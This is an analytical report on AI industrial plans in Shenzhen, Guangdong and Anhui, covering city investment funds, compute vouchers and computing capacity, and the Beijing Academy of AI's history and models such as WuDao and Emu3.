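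On 31 May 2023, one day after Beijing, Shenzhen issued its first AI plan since the release of ChatGPT. The plan's title refers to "high-quality development" and "high-level application" of AI in 2023 and 2024, but not to general AI. Officials also published a list of settings in city life where companies could try out their technology. Ping An Securities (2023) told investors in *三地政策利好通用人工智能发展* that the plan would help general AI, but the details it highlighted were AI for "thousands of industries" and more intelligent robots for production. It used "general AI" in the weaker sense of versatile software.

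Computing power was the other main concern. Deng reported in *Chinese tech hub Shenzhen pushes action plan to boost city's computing resources* that Shenzhen would build a platform to share out scarce computing power and would start the third phase of Pengcheng Cloud Brain by the end of 2023. Cloud Brain is the AI supercomputer of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that opened in the city in 2018.

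Cloud Brain III has taken much longer to build than its prominence in the plans might suggest. In October 2024, *Shenzhen, China's AI Pioneer* (Luo and Chen, 2024) listed it as the main computing project in a new plan of 22 measures. In March 2025 officials were still calling for the machine to start up as soon as possible. *光明区发布AI三年行动计划* (雷 and 黎, 2026) reports that only part of it was running by October 2026, and that it will reach 16,000 petaflops when complete, which would make it China's largest single scientific facility for AI.

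Peng Cheng Laboratory's role goes beyond the machine. The city's plan for 2025 and 2026, which the trade site Laoyaoba reproduced, puts it at the head of a group of AI laboratories that includes two named after the districts of Guangming and Futian. The laboratory has also helped produce a standard for robot movement data and an open dataset that follows the standard. The plan gives it no task related to general AI. It works more like a public utility, supplying computing power, data and research that local companies can use.

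In Shenzhen's 2025–2026 plan, general AI appears only in the introduction, as a "strategic opportunity" for the city to seize, and not in any of the 18 tasks. Officials wanted at least 100 popular AI products, including phones, glasses, home devices, robots, and hardware cabinets with a large model already installed. They also wanted the city to have more than 3,000 AI companies by the end of 2026 and the industry to grow by more than 20 percent a year. A companion plan covered only AI devices. It aimed to build a leading national and global cluster of device makers, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Accelerating the Development of Artificial Intelligence Terminal Industry* (2025).

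The 2025–2026 plan does include some research. Task 9 supports new theory for algorithms, very large models and "spatial intelligence", meaning models that understand three-dimensional space. It is most detailed on robots, from the "brain" model to the motors, sensors and lightweight frames. The plan has little on safety. Officials promise to make large models more trustworthy and, in a task about conferences and competitions, to guide companies through registration.

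Shenzhen's latest general plan covers 2026 to 2028. *深圳新目标！到2028年AI核心产业规模超3000亿元* (王, 2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report, describes its 23 tasks in six areas, all under the national "AI+" slogan. The plan aims for the core AI industry to grow from about 220 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 300 billion (about $42 billion) in 2028. That is about 11 percent a year, roughly half the rate in the previous plan. The new plan also moves the deadline for reaching 3,000 companies from 2026 to 2028. The city had counted about 2,600 by the end of 2025, but only those above an official size threshold, so officials may have tightened the definition as well as extended the deadline.

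Basic research comes first in the plan's list of six areas, but here it means using AI to do scientific research. Public science parks and leading companies are to build a model for scientific discovery, and other tasks cover drugs, materials and quantum technology. The plan also aims for 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2028, two years ahead of the national target. Shenzhen's Guangming district promptly adopted the same figure and date.

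### Guangdong and Anhui

In November 2023, Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, published a plan with general AI in its title. The plan aimed to make the province a national leader in the "general AI industry". *Guangdong to establish national hub for the AI industry by 2025* (Qiu, 2023) reports that the main targets were more than 2,000 AI companies and a core industry worth over 300 billion yuan by 2025. The province also wanted to lead the country in computing power by then, according to Global Times.

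These are targets for the whole AI industry, and a province could meet them without making any progress toward AGI. A draft plan from Guangzhou, the provincial capital, also sets targets for the wider industry. *广州市促进人工智能产业链高质量发展行动方案（2024—2026年）*, from the city's science bureau (广州市科学技术局), cites the general AI plan as one of its grounds. It proposes one platform for sharing computing power, 10 industrial parks, 100 demonstrations and 1,000 important companies, with an emphasis on manufacturing, cars, health and city management. General AI does not appear in the draft's overall goals.

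Guangdong's officials paid more attention to risk. According to the trade newspaper 中国电子报, they planned different rules for high-, medium- and low-risk uses of AI, depending on where people use a system and how many it affects. They also called for scientific monitoring, early warning and assessment of hazards from general AI. The language resembles that of disaster management, though the examples are more ordinary concerns about fraud, jobs, privacy and ethics.

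Guangdong soon dropped the term from the titles of its policies. Chen reported in *China’s Guangdong unveils initiatives to boost AI industry* that the province issued 45 measures on AI for "thousands of industries" in June 2024, with a target of 440 billion yuan for 2027. The Guangdong Provincial Government's *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries* (2024) also covers specialized chips, sensors, industrial software and Chinese-language data. HKTDC's *Guangdong Unveils Action Plan for AI-Powered Development Across All Scenarios* describes a later plan that lists 63 uses of AI in seven areas, from research to public welfare.

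Anhui's provincial government took general AI more seriously. The term appears in the title of its *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）*, in the plan's main goal and in many of its tasks. The plan aimed for Anhui to be among the first places to enter "the era of general AI" by 2025. It does not define that era, but it describes the conditions for it: plenty of computing power, open data, leading large models, many uses and many companies. Its formula for the industry is "1+N+X", meaning one general model, a number of industry models built on it, and an open-ended set of applications.

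The "one" almost certainly refers to Spark, a model from iFlytek, a speech-technology company in the provincial capital, Hefei. Anhui's plan mentions the province's early lead in "cognitive" large models, the term iFlytek used for Spark. Officials wanted a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) that could reason across every school subject, write code and handle images and speech. They also wanted it to run entirely on Chinese hardware and software. They aimed for 14,000 petaflops of computing power by 2025, according to Xinhua's *East China's Anhui to boost artificial intelligence innovations* (2023).

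In one unusual task, "Explore other paths to general AI", the province supports brain-inspired AI, embodied AI and symbolic computing, in which a program reasons with explicit facts and rules. It wants researchers to combine symbolic methods with neural networks, combine data with knowledge, and connect perception, understanding and decision-making in one system. It says it aims to lead international research on general AI.

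This is the clearest statement in any of the local plans that large language models might not be enough. It is more specific than Beijing's measure 11 because it lists what a new approach should combine. But as in Beijing, the task has no budget or deadline of its own, and it comes after long passages on improving and selling large models.

Anhui's safety provisions are also the most technical. Officials call for defenses against inputs designed to fool a model, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and model theft. They want researchers to anticipate the safety problems of new general AI technology, which suggests they expect later systems to raise different risks. Products would go through safety tests before reaching the market.

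Tao and colleagues describe the Anhui and Guangdong guidelines as "aimed at building AGI". That description fits only part of Anhui's plan and doesn't fit Guangdong's targets well. Even in Anhui's plan, the "era of general AI" seems to mean a time when large models are used everywhere, since the plan measures progress mainly by computing power, model performance and applications.

Anhui has kept the term longer than the others. In August 2025 it issued a second version of its policies for the "general AI industry", which Taibo's *Anhui Province issues Several Policies for Building a High Ground for Innovation* (2025) summarizes. The new version rewards good uses of specialized models, and GMT8 Press' *Anhui* (2025) reports support for AI in scientific research. By December the provincial Party committee was using "general" to describe a kind of large model, calling for advanced "general large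 models" in its proposal for the next five-year plan, according to GMT8 Press' *Anhui "15th Five-Year Plan" proposal* (2025).

### What each place took from Beijing, and why they differ

The table compares the main 2023 plans with later ones. Shenzhen's entries on research, targets and safety come from the plan for 2025 and 2026.

| Place | Term used | Basic research and other routes | Industry and application targets | Safety | Latest successor |
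|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | General AI, in the title and goals | Theory of general AI; agents, embodied AI, brain-inspired AI | Core industry of 300 billion yuan by 2025 | Security assessments, independent tests, research on intent alignment | Measures on AI agents, July 2026 |
| Shanghai | Large models in the title; general AI twice in the text | Theory of general AI; embodied AI; new architectures | None in 2023; 3,000 manufacturers using AI, set in 2025 | Security assessments; test center for safety and ethics | Measures to widen AI use, July 2025; factory plan, August 2025 |
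| Shenzhen | AI in the title; general AI in the 2025 introduction | Algorithm theory; embodied AI as an industry | More than 3,000 companies and 100 popular products by 2026 | Help with registration; more trustworthy models | Action plan for 2026–2028, September 2026 |
| Guangdong | General AI, in the title | A "relatively complete" innovation system for general AI | More than 2,000 companies and 300 billion yuan by 2025 | Rules by level of risk; monitoring of general AI hazards | Plan with 63 uses of AI |
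| Anhui | General AI, in the title and goals | Brain-inspired, embodied and symbolic AI | National lead in general and industry models by 2025 | Defenses against attacks, tests before sale, research on future risks | General AI policies "Version 2.0", August 2025 |

Anhui's plan borrowed the most from Beijing's. Its aim of becoming a globally influential "source" of AI innovation repeats the title of Beijing's implementation plan almost word for word. Anhui also adopted Beijing's ideas of a crowdsourcing platform for detailed data labeling and of having non-profit bodies help set tests for large models. It added symbolic AI, reliance on a local "cognitive" model, and the title "general AI demonstration city" for successful places, which gave mayors an incentive to compete.

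Shanghai's plan shares less of Beijing's wording. The closest match is the measure on services that could influence public opinion, a category both cities took from national rules. Shenzhen published its plan too soon after Beijing's to have copied the final text, although Beijing's drafts were already public. The similarities between the Shenzhen and Beijing plans more likely come from the Politburo's sentence and a chip shortage that affected everyone.

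Local industry explains much of the remaining difference between the plans. Beijing's officials could promise research on new theories because people in the city's universities and companies were already doing it. Shanghai's banks, carmakers, chip factories and drug companies are possible customers for specialized models, so the city's plans cover finance and manufacturing more than the nature of intelligence.

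Shenzhen is a manufacturing center, and was the first Chinese city to pass 5 trillion yuan in yearly industrial output, according to *深圳市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (Shenzhen Municipal Government, 2026). Huawei supplies AI chips there, and Tencent supplies models. *全链自主创新 全域场景落地 深圳人工智能产业加速融入千行百业* (邹, 2026) describes a 15-kilometer strip of robot companies where engineers can finish a drawing, collect the parts and test a prototype on the same day. Shenzhen therefore has good reason to focus on building AI into products. Anhui has far fewer large companies, but it has iFlytek and the University of Science and Technology of China, which may be why its plan combines one company's model with ambitious research.

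The effect of local industry is clearest in embodied AI, because every one of these places except Guangdong gives it a distinct role in its plans. Beijing and Anhui treat it as a route to general AI, while Shanghai wants robots in its factories and streets. Shenzhen's revised robot plan of June 2026 sets a target of an industry worth at least 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) and more than 1,200 companies by 2027, according to 王's *深圳如何打造全球具身智能高地？* (2026).

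The plans are most alike in their demand for computing power. All five governments want more of it, and most want it to come from Chinese chips. In 2023, experts cited by Huanqiu were already warning local governments not to rush into duplicate projects.

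## How much public money and computing power stand behind the plans?

Chinese cities put money into AI mainly by buying shares in companies, paying part of developers' bills for computing power, and building computing centers. Beijing has announced the largest city fund, of 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion). Most published figures are upper limits or targets, and officials have said much less about what they have paid out.

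### Investment funds

Beijing's fund will run for 15 years and focus on AI, robotics and other future industries, according to the trade site ijiwei. In Yicai's *Beijing to Invest up to USD13.7 Billion in AI and Robotics Startups*, a city official put the fund's size at up to 100 billion yuan and said it aimed to direct private capital toward research and commercial projects.

In a government guidance fund, a city contributes some of the capital, often through a state-owned company, and invites other investors to add theirs. The fund's managers then buy shares in companies, either directly or through smaller funds. Unlike a subsidy, the investment can return money to the city if a company does well. When Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026, the plan was for a "small investment" from the government to attract "large capital" from the private sector (Song, 2026, *Guangzhou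 Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*).

The size of a guidance fund is therefore often the amount a city hopes to raise and invest over many years, and the city's own contribution can be much smaller. If Beijing's fund invested the same amount each year, it would invest a little under 7 billion yuan annually. The Beijing Municipal Finance Bureau reported general revenue of 668 billion yuan for 2025 in its *关于北京市2025年预算执行情况和2026年预算的报告* (2026), so the fund's annual investment would equal about 1 percent of that revenue.

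Adding up the announced funds can also count the same money twice. In January 2024 Beijing set up four funds with a total of 50 billion yuan for AI, health care, robotics and information technology, according to TechNode's *ZhipuAI secures state-run funding as China promotes AI* (2024). These may well be part of the 100 billion yuan announced a year later. Individual investments can be small. The first phase of another Beijing fund, for AI innovation, provided 350 million yuan for 26 projects (Du, 2024, *Beijing goes all out to fund AI tech*), an average of about 13 million yuan each.

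Shenzhen announced a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics in February 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025). Shanghai's economy commission wants the city's parent fund for AI to invest in young, small companies alongside district funds and private investors. The commission's July 2025 measures do not give the fund's size. The central government has a separate 60 billion yuan AI fund, which McKay describes in *Inside China's State-Backed $8.2 Billion AI Investment Strategy*.

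### How a voucher works

A compute voucher is a public subsidy that pays part of a bill for computing power. In Beijing, a developer pays for rented computing power, then sends the city its contract, invoices and usage records to claim a refund. In Shenzhen, the developer uses the voucher to pay part of the bill, and the computing company redeems it with the city after providing the service, according to the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026). Both cities require the supplier and the customer to be independent of each other, so that a company cannot collect a subsidy for renting machines to itself.

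Model vouchers pay part of the cost of using someone else's model, and data vouchers do the same for training data. The table shows the main offers.

| Voucher | Total announced | Largest share of the bill | Most per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, computing, 2025 | Not stated | 20% | 30 million yuan |
| Beijing, computing, 2026: research institutions | Not stated | 50% | 30 million yuan |
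| Beijing, computing, 2026: everyone else | Not stated | 10–20% | 0.3–5 million yuan |
| Beijing's E-Town development zone, computing | 100 million yuan a year | 30% | 20 million yuan |
| E-Town, models | 100 million yuan a year | 50% | 5 million yuan |
| Shanghai, computing | 600 million yuan | 30%; up to 100% for a year with district help | Not stated |
| Shanghai, models | 300 million yuan | 50% | 5 million yuan |
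| Shanghai, data | 100 million yuan | 30% | 5 million yuan |
| Shenzhen, computing | 500 million yuan a year | 50%; 60% for new companies | 10 million yuan |
| Shenzhen, models | 100 million yuan a year | Not stated | 2 million yuan |
| Shenzhen, data | 50 million yuan | 30% | 2 million yuan |

The E-Town figures come from two Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area guides, *经开区2025年下半年“算力券”办事指南* on computing vouchers and *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026) on model vouchers. Shenzhen's yearly totals for computing and models come from Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024), and its yearly total for data comes from Fu's *500 million yuan training coupons, 100 million yuan model coupons* (2024).

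### Who qualifies

Beijing's rules for computing subsidies changed a good deal between 2025 and 2026. The first version, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券补贴申报说明* (2025), favored large companies. To claim for training a large model, an applicant needed computing bills of at least 80 million yuan (about $11 million). Companies that rented out models faced the same minimum, and their platforms also had to process at least 1 trillion tokens a day.

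A third category covered "general agents", one of the research paths in the city's 2023 measures. The minimum bill was 20 million yuan, and the agent needed official registration and more than 50,000 users a day. These conditions suited successful commercial products, and a research prototype such as BIGAI's TongTong would hardly have had enough users to qualify.

The 2026 version, *算力券政策申报说明*, is much more generous to research. New-type R&D institutions in Beijing can claim up to half the cost of computing for work on world models, embodied AI, AI for science and agents. Companies with industrial or applied projects can claim a fifth, up to 5 million yuan. Open-source projects can also claim up to a fifth, with a limit of 1 million yuan, and newly registered models get at most 300,000 yuan. The rules also exclude equipment that national authorities have called unsafe or advised against using,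 which could rule out some foreign chips.

BAAI and BIGAI both seem to be the kind of institution the top rate is meant for. The maximum award of 30 million yuan would cover half of a 60 million yuan computing bill. If a leading chip rents for $2 an hour, 60 million yuan would rent about 480 chips for a year. A laboratory could run serious experiments with that many, but the largest developers train their models on tens of thousands.

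Shenzhen sets a much lower threshold. Companies, universities and research institutes can apply once they spend 500,000 yuan a year renting computing power for large models, according to the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025). Even so, 50 recipients claiming the maximum would use up the yearly budget.

### Money announced and money paid

A total such as Shanghai's 600 million yuan is the most the city plans to give out. Before a developer receives any of it, someone has to rent the machines, file a claim and pass an audit. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) asks applicants to log the start and end of every computing job to the second. In the sample form, a developer rented 128 chips for 90 days and used them 88 percent of the time.

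None of these documents gives the total a city has paid in vouchers, but Shenzhen's budget suggests how large they might be relative to other science spending. The Shenzhen Municipal Finance Bureau's *关于深圳市2025年预算执行情况和2026年预算草案的报告* (2026) lists 37 billion yuan for science and technology in 2026, including 9.1 billion for research and development grants. At least 30 percent of those grants must go to basic and applied basic research. The report has no separate line for computing vouchers, but they appear to come out of the same grants. If developers claimed the full 500 million yuan, the vouchers would take up about 5 percent of the grant money.

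Shenzhen officials also promised 4.5 billion yuan of AI support for 2025, including vouchers and other subsidies. But the city and its districts still had to raise this money from several sources, according to Huanqiu's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券”* (2025).

Subsidies can also end early, so a two-year voucher program is weak evidence of a long commitment. In 2025 Beijing's finance officials reviewed 84 existing spending policies of all kinds and recommended that 73 be changed, improved or dropped, according to the Beijing Municipal Finance Bureau's *关于2025年预算绩效管理情况的说明*. Shenzhen's finance bureau says it will strictly limit public spending in competitive industries and pay for new industrial policies mainly by cutting ineffective ones.

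### What 60,000 petaflops can mean

Beijing had 60,000 petaflops of computing capacity at the end of 2025, 38,000 of it added that year, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. The announcement does not state the numerical precision, which greatly affects the figure because a chip can do many more operations per second with shorter, less exact numbers.

If officials counted 16-bit operations, which developers commonly use for training, Beijing's total would equal about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The H100, a 2022 chip still commonly used as a yardstick, does about 1 petaflops at that precision. If officials counted 8-bit operations, the total would equal only about 30,000 H100s. The actual number of chips is probably higher, since many are likely to be slower than an H100. Huawei's Ascend 910B does roughly a third as much 16-bit work, so it would take about 180,000 of them to reach the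 16-bit total.

On the 16-bit assumption, Beijing has enough computing power for several large training projects, but one developer could not necessarily use it all. A large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them, while the total covers machines across the whole city. The total also does not show who owns the machines or how busy they are. The city's public platform, which had passed 10,000 petaflops by March 2025, could account for only part of it.

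The growth is also a little puzzling. In September 2025 a city official put the capacity at just over 33,000 petaflops, according to ChainCatcher's *Deputy Director of Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology* (2025). If both figures are right and were measured the same way, Beijing added about 27,000 petaflops in under four months, more than its total at the start of the year. Some large centers may have opened late in the year, or the later count may have included machines that the earlier one left out.

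Beijing's January 2026 plan calls for a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, China Daily reports. Even if the chips were no faster than the Ascend 910B, the cluster would increase the city's computing capacity by about half. Shanghai aimed to reach 100,000 petaflops by the end of 2025, well above Beijing's total. Shenzhen plans to connect its unfinished Pengcheng Cloud Brain III with computing centers elsewhere in China, according to Luo and Chen.

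### Cities as shareholders

City funds have also bought stakes in companies that build large models. The best-documented case is Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and develops the GLM models. Beijing's AI fund invested in early 2024, but Zhipu did not disclose the amount.

Other cities then invested in Zhipu. In March 2025 the company raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including Hangzhou government funds, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Zhipu secures over $140 million in new strategic funding* (2025). Later that month Huafa Group, a state company in Zhuhai, invested another 500 million yuan, according to The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm*. Shanghai's state investors added 1 billion yuan in July, according to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds*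 (2025). An AI-generated timeline on the Caixin page lists a further 200 million yuan from Beijing's fund in April and an investment from Chengdu.

The amounts traceable to a single city total 1.7 billion yuan, plus whatever part of the March round came from Hangzhou. By comparison, Digitimes puts Zhipu's total fundraising at more than 16 billion yuan, from technology companies as well as the state. Zhipu then raised over HK$4.3 billion (about $550 million) when it listed in Hong Kong, according to Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. It planned to spend about 70 percent of the net proceeds on research into general-purpose models.

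Wallstreetcn's *Behind this wave of AI companies going public* (2026) reports that Shanghai's state investors also backed MiniMax, another developer of large models, and several local chip companies, though the amounts are not clear. A city that invests in such companies may want better AI, a financial return, or for a promising company to open its next office there. The competition to invest in Zhipu suggests that attracting offices matters a good deal.

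AI companies in Beijing raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, over 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). That is almost as much as Beijing's own fund is supposed to invest in 15 years. The figure covers the whole AI sector, and the city does not say how much came from public funds.

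### The institutes' budgets

Neither BAAI nor BIGAI appears to publish an annual budget, and there is no reliable public figure for what Beijing gives either of them. City grants would most likely pass through the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission, which publishes yearly accounts (most recently *2025年度部门决算（公开）*). But an institute can have several funders, so its total budget can't be worked out from a commission grant alone.

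Under Shanghai's July 2025 measures, a leading scientist who sets up a new AI research institution in the city can receive up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) over three to five years. The maximum is equivalent to about 100 to 170 million yuan a year, many times the largest computing voucher. BAAI and BIGAI may receive different amounts, since both are in Beijing and began under earlier rules.

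### Research or adoption?

The largest funds do not publish how they divide their investments, so the share of city money that goes to frontier research cannot be calculated. The vouchers allow a rough estimate for smaller sums. Shenzhen's offers from December 2024 total 750 million yuan, with two-thirds for training models and 100 million yuan for applications in key industries. Because "training" includes adapting an existing model to a company's needs, the share for frontier work must be well below two-thirds. In Shanghai, at least 30 percent of the voucher money is for adoption, since model vouchers pay for using other companies' models. The computing and data vouchers can support either research or applications.

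Shanghai's July 2025 measures also have a category for frontier technology, which includes "new-generation general AI" along with chips, embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces. Researchers could therefore still apply for money under that name, although the city's main plan no longer used it. The city will normally pay up to 30 percent of a frontier project's cost, to a maximum of 50 million yuan. The measures also subsidize robot sales, new software and demonstration projects, but give no total for these subsidies or for frontier technology.

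William Hannas, lead analyst at CSET, told The Washington Times (2025) that 30 to 40 percent of Chinese government spending on efforts to reach AGI may go to alternatives to large generative models. He based this estimate on the number of funding items in government documents from 2024 and 2025, and said that no one knows the exact spending. Counting items gives a small grant for brain-inspired AI the same weight as a huge computing center, so the true share could be much lower. The estimate also covers government spending in general, and cities may divide their money differently.

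By any of these measures, the cities spend far less than the largest American companies. The Star's *Shenzhen showers AI companies, workers with cash to boost local industry* (2024) made the same point about Shenzhen's subsidies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, more than $1.1 billion a day, they would spend the equivalent of Beijing's 15-year fund in less than two weeks. Their spending is more comparable to what Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance invest in their own data centers, which is not part of the cities' budgets.

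## What is BAAI, and what has it built?

BAAI, called Zhiyuan in Chinese, is a research institute that the city of Beijing helped found in 2018. In 2021 its researchers announced WuDao 2.0, then the largest AI model in the world by number of parameters. Companies have since taken the lead in Chinese language models, and people who worked on WuDao founded or led some of those companies. BAAI now concentrates on models of images, video and the physical world, and on software that other developers can use.

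### Founding and leadership

Beijing's science commission and the Haidian district government set up BAAI with support from the science ministry, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). Deng's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018) reports that the science minister and Beijing's mayor attended the launch. That day, the city also issued an AI action plan that called for frontier research, joint laboratories and an open platform for AI services, according to Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018). DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) lists Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies including Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi among BAAI's backers.

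One of BAAI's main early programs paid scientists who mostly worked elsewhere. It aimed to recruit 300 leading AI experts in three years, give them a generous stipend and let them choose their own projects, as long as they avoided an unpublished list of excluded topics. DigiChina found that BAAI had accepted 65 people by January 2020, only four of them from the private sector. The Beijing Municipal Government later said BAAI had "assisted in publishing" more than 1,470 papers in its first three years. Many of the authors probably had university jobs too, which makes it hard to separate BAAI's achievements from those of Tsinghua and Peking University.

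Like other new-type R&D institutions, BAAI has a board and a director. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was its first head and now chairs the board. Wang Zhongyuan, who came from the video company Kuaishou, has run the institute since 2024.

### What its leaders say about AGI

BAAI began with a strong interest in the brain. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) placed it among China's brain-inspired laboratories rather than with the developers of conventional large models, and reported that it planned to combine neuroscience, cognitive science and computing to build "strong artificial intelligence".

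At BAAI's 2023 conference, Huang described three routes to AGI: training large models on huge amounts of data, training embodied systems by trial and error in a real or simulated world, and copying a brain in detail. BAAI has worked on all three. Its brain simulations have started far below the scale of a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. In 2024 its researchers and their colleagues published a model of a roundworm that linked 136 of the animal's 302 neurons to a simulated body. The virtual worm could move toward food.

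By 2026 Huang was much more certain about large models. In an interview published in English in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he said the path to AGI is to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next token. He argued that all intelligence uses the past to predict the future, so a system that gets better at prediction becomes more intelligent. He thinks this works for any kind of data, including images, robot movements and measurements of molecules, so developers can train on other data if text is running out.

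Huang also said AGI already exists "to a certain extent", using a weak definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as people do. He added that if AGI requires self-awareness, it has not arrived, or at least the question is open. His definition does not require a machine to match people at most cognitive tasks, so AGI in that stronger sense could still be some way off even if he is right.

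Huang's case for prediction is incomplete, because a system that predicts well may still be poor at choosing goals or acting on them, and success with language does not guarantee success with physics. He accepts that nobody fully understands why large models work, but he doesn't think engineers should wait for a theory. He compares these engineers to the Wright brothers, who flew before aerodynamics was mature.

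Wang is more cautious about the physical world. In June 2026 he told the China Securities Journal that research on world models is at an early stage and that researchers have not settled on a method. He expected at least three to five more years of development. He also said that people who call video generators world models are misusing the term, because a generator trained on films can show a pig flying.

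### WuDao 2.0 and its 1.75 trillion parameters

BAAI announced WuDao 2.0 in June 2021, a year after OpenAI released GPT-3. Tang Jie of Tsinghua led about 100 scientists on the project. The model handled text and images and had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times GPT-3's 175 billion. Hannas and colleagues described it as "comparable to GPT-3".

The parameter counts are much less comparable. GPT-3 is a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters to process every token. WuDao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only one or a few of them. Its size can be written in two ways:

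- total parameters = shared parameters + (number of experts × size of each expert)
- active parameters = shared parameters + (experts used per token × size of each expert)

A model with 50 billion shared parameters and 100 experts of 17 billion each would have 1.75 trillion parameters in total. If the router picked two experts for each token, only 84 billion would be active, less than half of GPT-3's total. These figures are invented, and WuDao's real proportions were probably different, but they show how a model ten times the size of GPT-3 can do less computing per token.

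The extra parameters are still useful, because they give a model more room to store what it learns. But the computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. The total of 1.75 trillion is therefore a poor guide to how much BAAI spent or how capable the model was.

The project's software may have mattered more than its size. To train WuDao, researchers from Tsinghua and BAAI wrote FastMoE, a free program that spreads experts across many chips. The main alternative at the time depended on Google's hardware and software. A large group of Chinese researchers also got practice training big models through WuDao, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

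### How Emu turns pictures into tokens

BAAI's best-documented models are in the Emu series, which tests Huang's idea that next-token prediction can work for everything. *Emu* (2023) describes the first version, which tested the idea only partly. It predicted the next item in a sequence of text and images, but represented images as continuous numbers and needed a separate diffusion model to draw them, starting with random noise and removing it step by step until a picture appeared.

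The researchers removed that extra model in their next major design, *Emu3* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which turns images and video into tokens from a fixed list, much as language models do with text. Its tokenizer converts an image into a grid of codes, each chosen from 32,768 possibilities. Each side of the grid is one-eighth the length of the image's side in pixels, so a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid, or 4,096 tokens.

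For video, each token also covers four frames. Five seconds at 24 frames a second is 120 frames, or 30 groups of four. At 4,096 tokens per group, the clip needs 122,880 tokens, which just fits in the 131,072 that Emu3 can handle at once.

A single transformer then learns from sequences that contain a caption, a few markers, the size of the image and the image's tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training reduces this error:

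loss = −Σ wᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

The weight *w* is 1 for text tokens and 0.5 for visual tokens, which would otherwise dominate training because there are so many of them. The model learns to generate images from examples where the caption comes first, and some of the training data puts the caption last so that the model also learns to describe images.

Emu3 has 8 billion parameters. The table gives some of its results, with higher scores better in every row.

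| Test | Emu3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval: does the picture match the request? | 0.66 | SDXL 0.55; DALL-E 3 0.67; Stable Diffusion 3 0.74 |
| VBench: overall quality of video | 80.96 | OpenSora 1.2 79.76; Kling 81.85; Gen-3 82.32 |
| OCRBench: reading text in images | 687 | LLaVA-1.6 532 |
| MMBench: answering questions about images | 58.5 | LLaVA-1.6 67.4 |

In a separate test, people compared images generated from 100 prompts and rated Emu3 about equal to OpenAI's DALL-E 3. This is good evidence that one training objective can come close to several specialized designs. However, Emu3 was not the best system at the time, and its scores for generating and understanding images come from versions that the team fine-tuned separately. Emu3 also learned partly from an American model, because the team used OpenAI's GPT-4V to write about a million captions for its training data.

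Nature published an article on Emu3 in early 2026. The China Securities Journal said the article was based on the later Emu3.5, but Huang said it was based on the original 2024 version. He also said the team had adapted Emu3 to control a robot, and that the adapted model did as well as specialized models on CALVIN, a test in which a simulated robot arm carries out a series of tasks.

BAAI's *Emu3.5* (2025) enlarged Emu3 to 34.1 billion parameters and trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. Much of the data came from 63 million internet videos, about 790 years of footage. The researchers took roughly one frame every four seconds and combined the frames with a transcript of the speech, so the model mostly learned how events unfold, such as the steps in a recipe. A better tokenizer cut the number of tokens per image to a quarter of what Emu3 needed.

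The team reported that Emu3.5 was about as good as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at making and editing pictures. It was better at producing stories and instructions that mix text with images, although an automated judge decided those comparisons. The team also found that the error on unfamiliar tasks kept falling as they used more computing power, which supports Huang's view that the method can improve with scale.

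But Emu3.5 does not follow Huang's theory strictly. Although the model still learns by predicting the next token, BAAI brought back some of the techniques it had removed from Emu3. Producing images one token at a time was slow, so the team adapted the trained model to predict all of an image's tokens together, in a process related to diffusion. This made image generation about 20 times faster. Emu3.5 also uses a diffusion model to turn its still frames into smooth video, and can use another to make pictures sharper.

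### World models, robots and agents

In June 2025 BAAI began a new series called WuJie. It included a world model for several types of data, a model for brain science and an "embodied brain" for robots, according to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (Liu, 2026). The series therefore kept all three routes that Huang had described in 2023.

A year later BAAI released Physis-v0.1, which takes a different approach from Emu. It compresses video, depth measurements, 3D shapes, and force and touch signals into one internal description of a scene, then predicts how that description will change. A robot planning to pick up a cup needs to know whether the cup will slip, but it doesn't need a picture of every reflection on the glass, and leaving out such details could make prediction easier. Wang described the change as a move from predicting the next token to predicting the next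 physical state.

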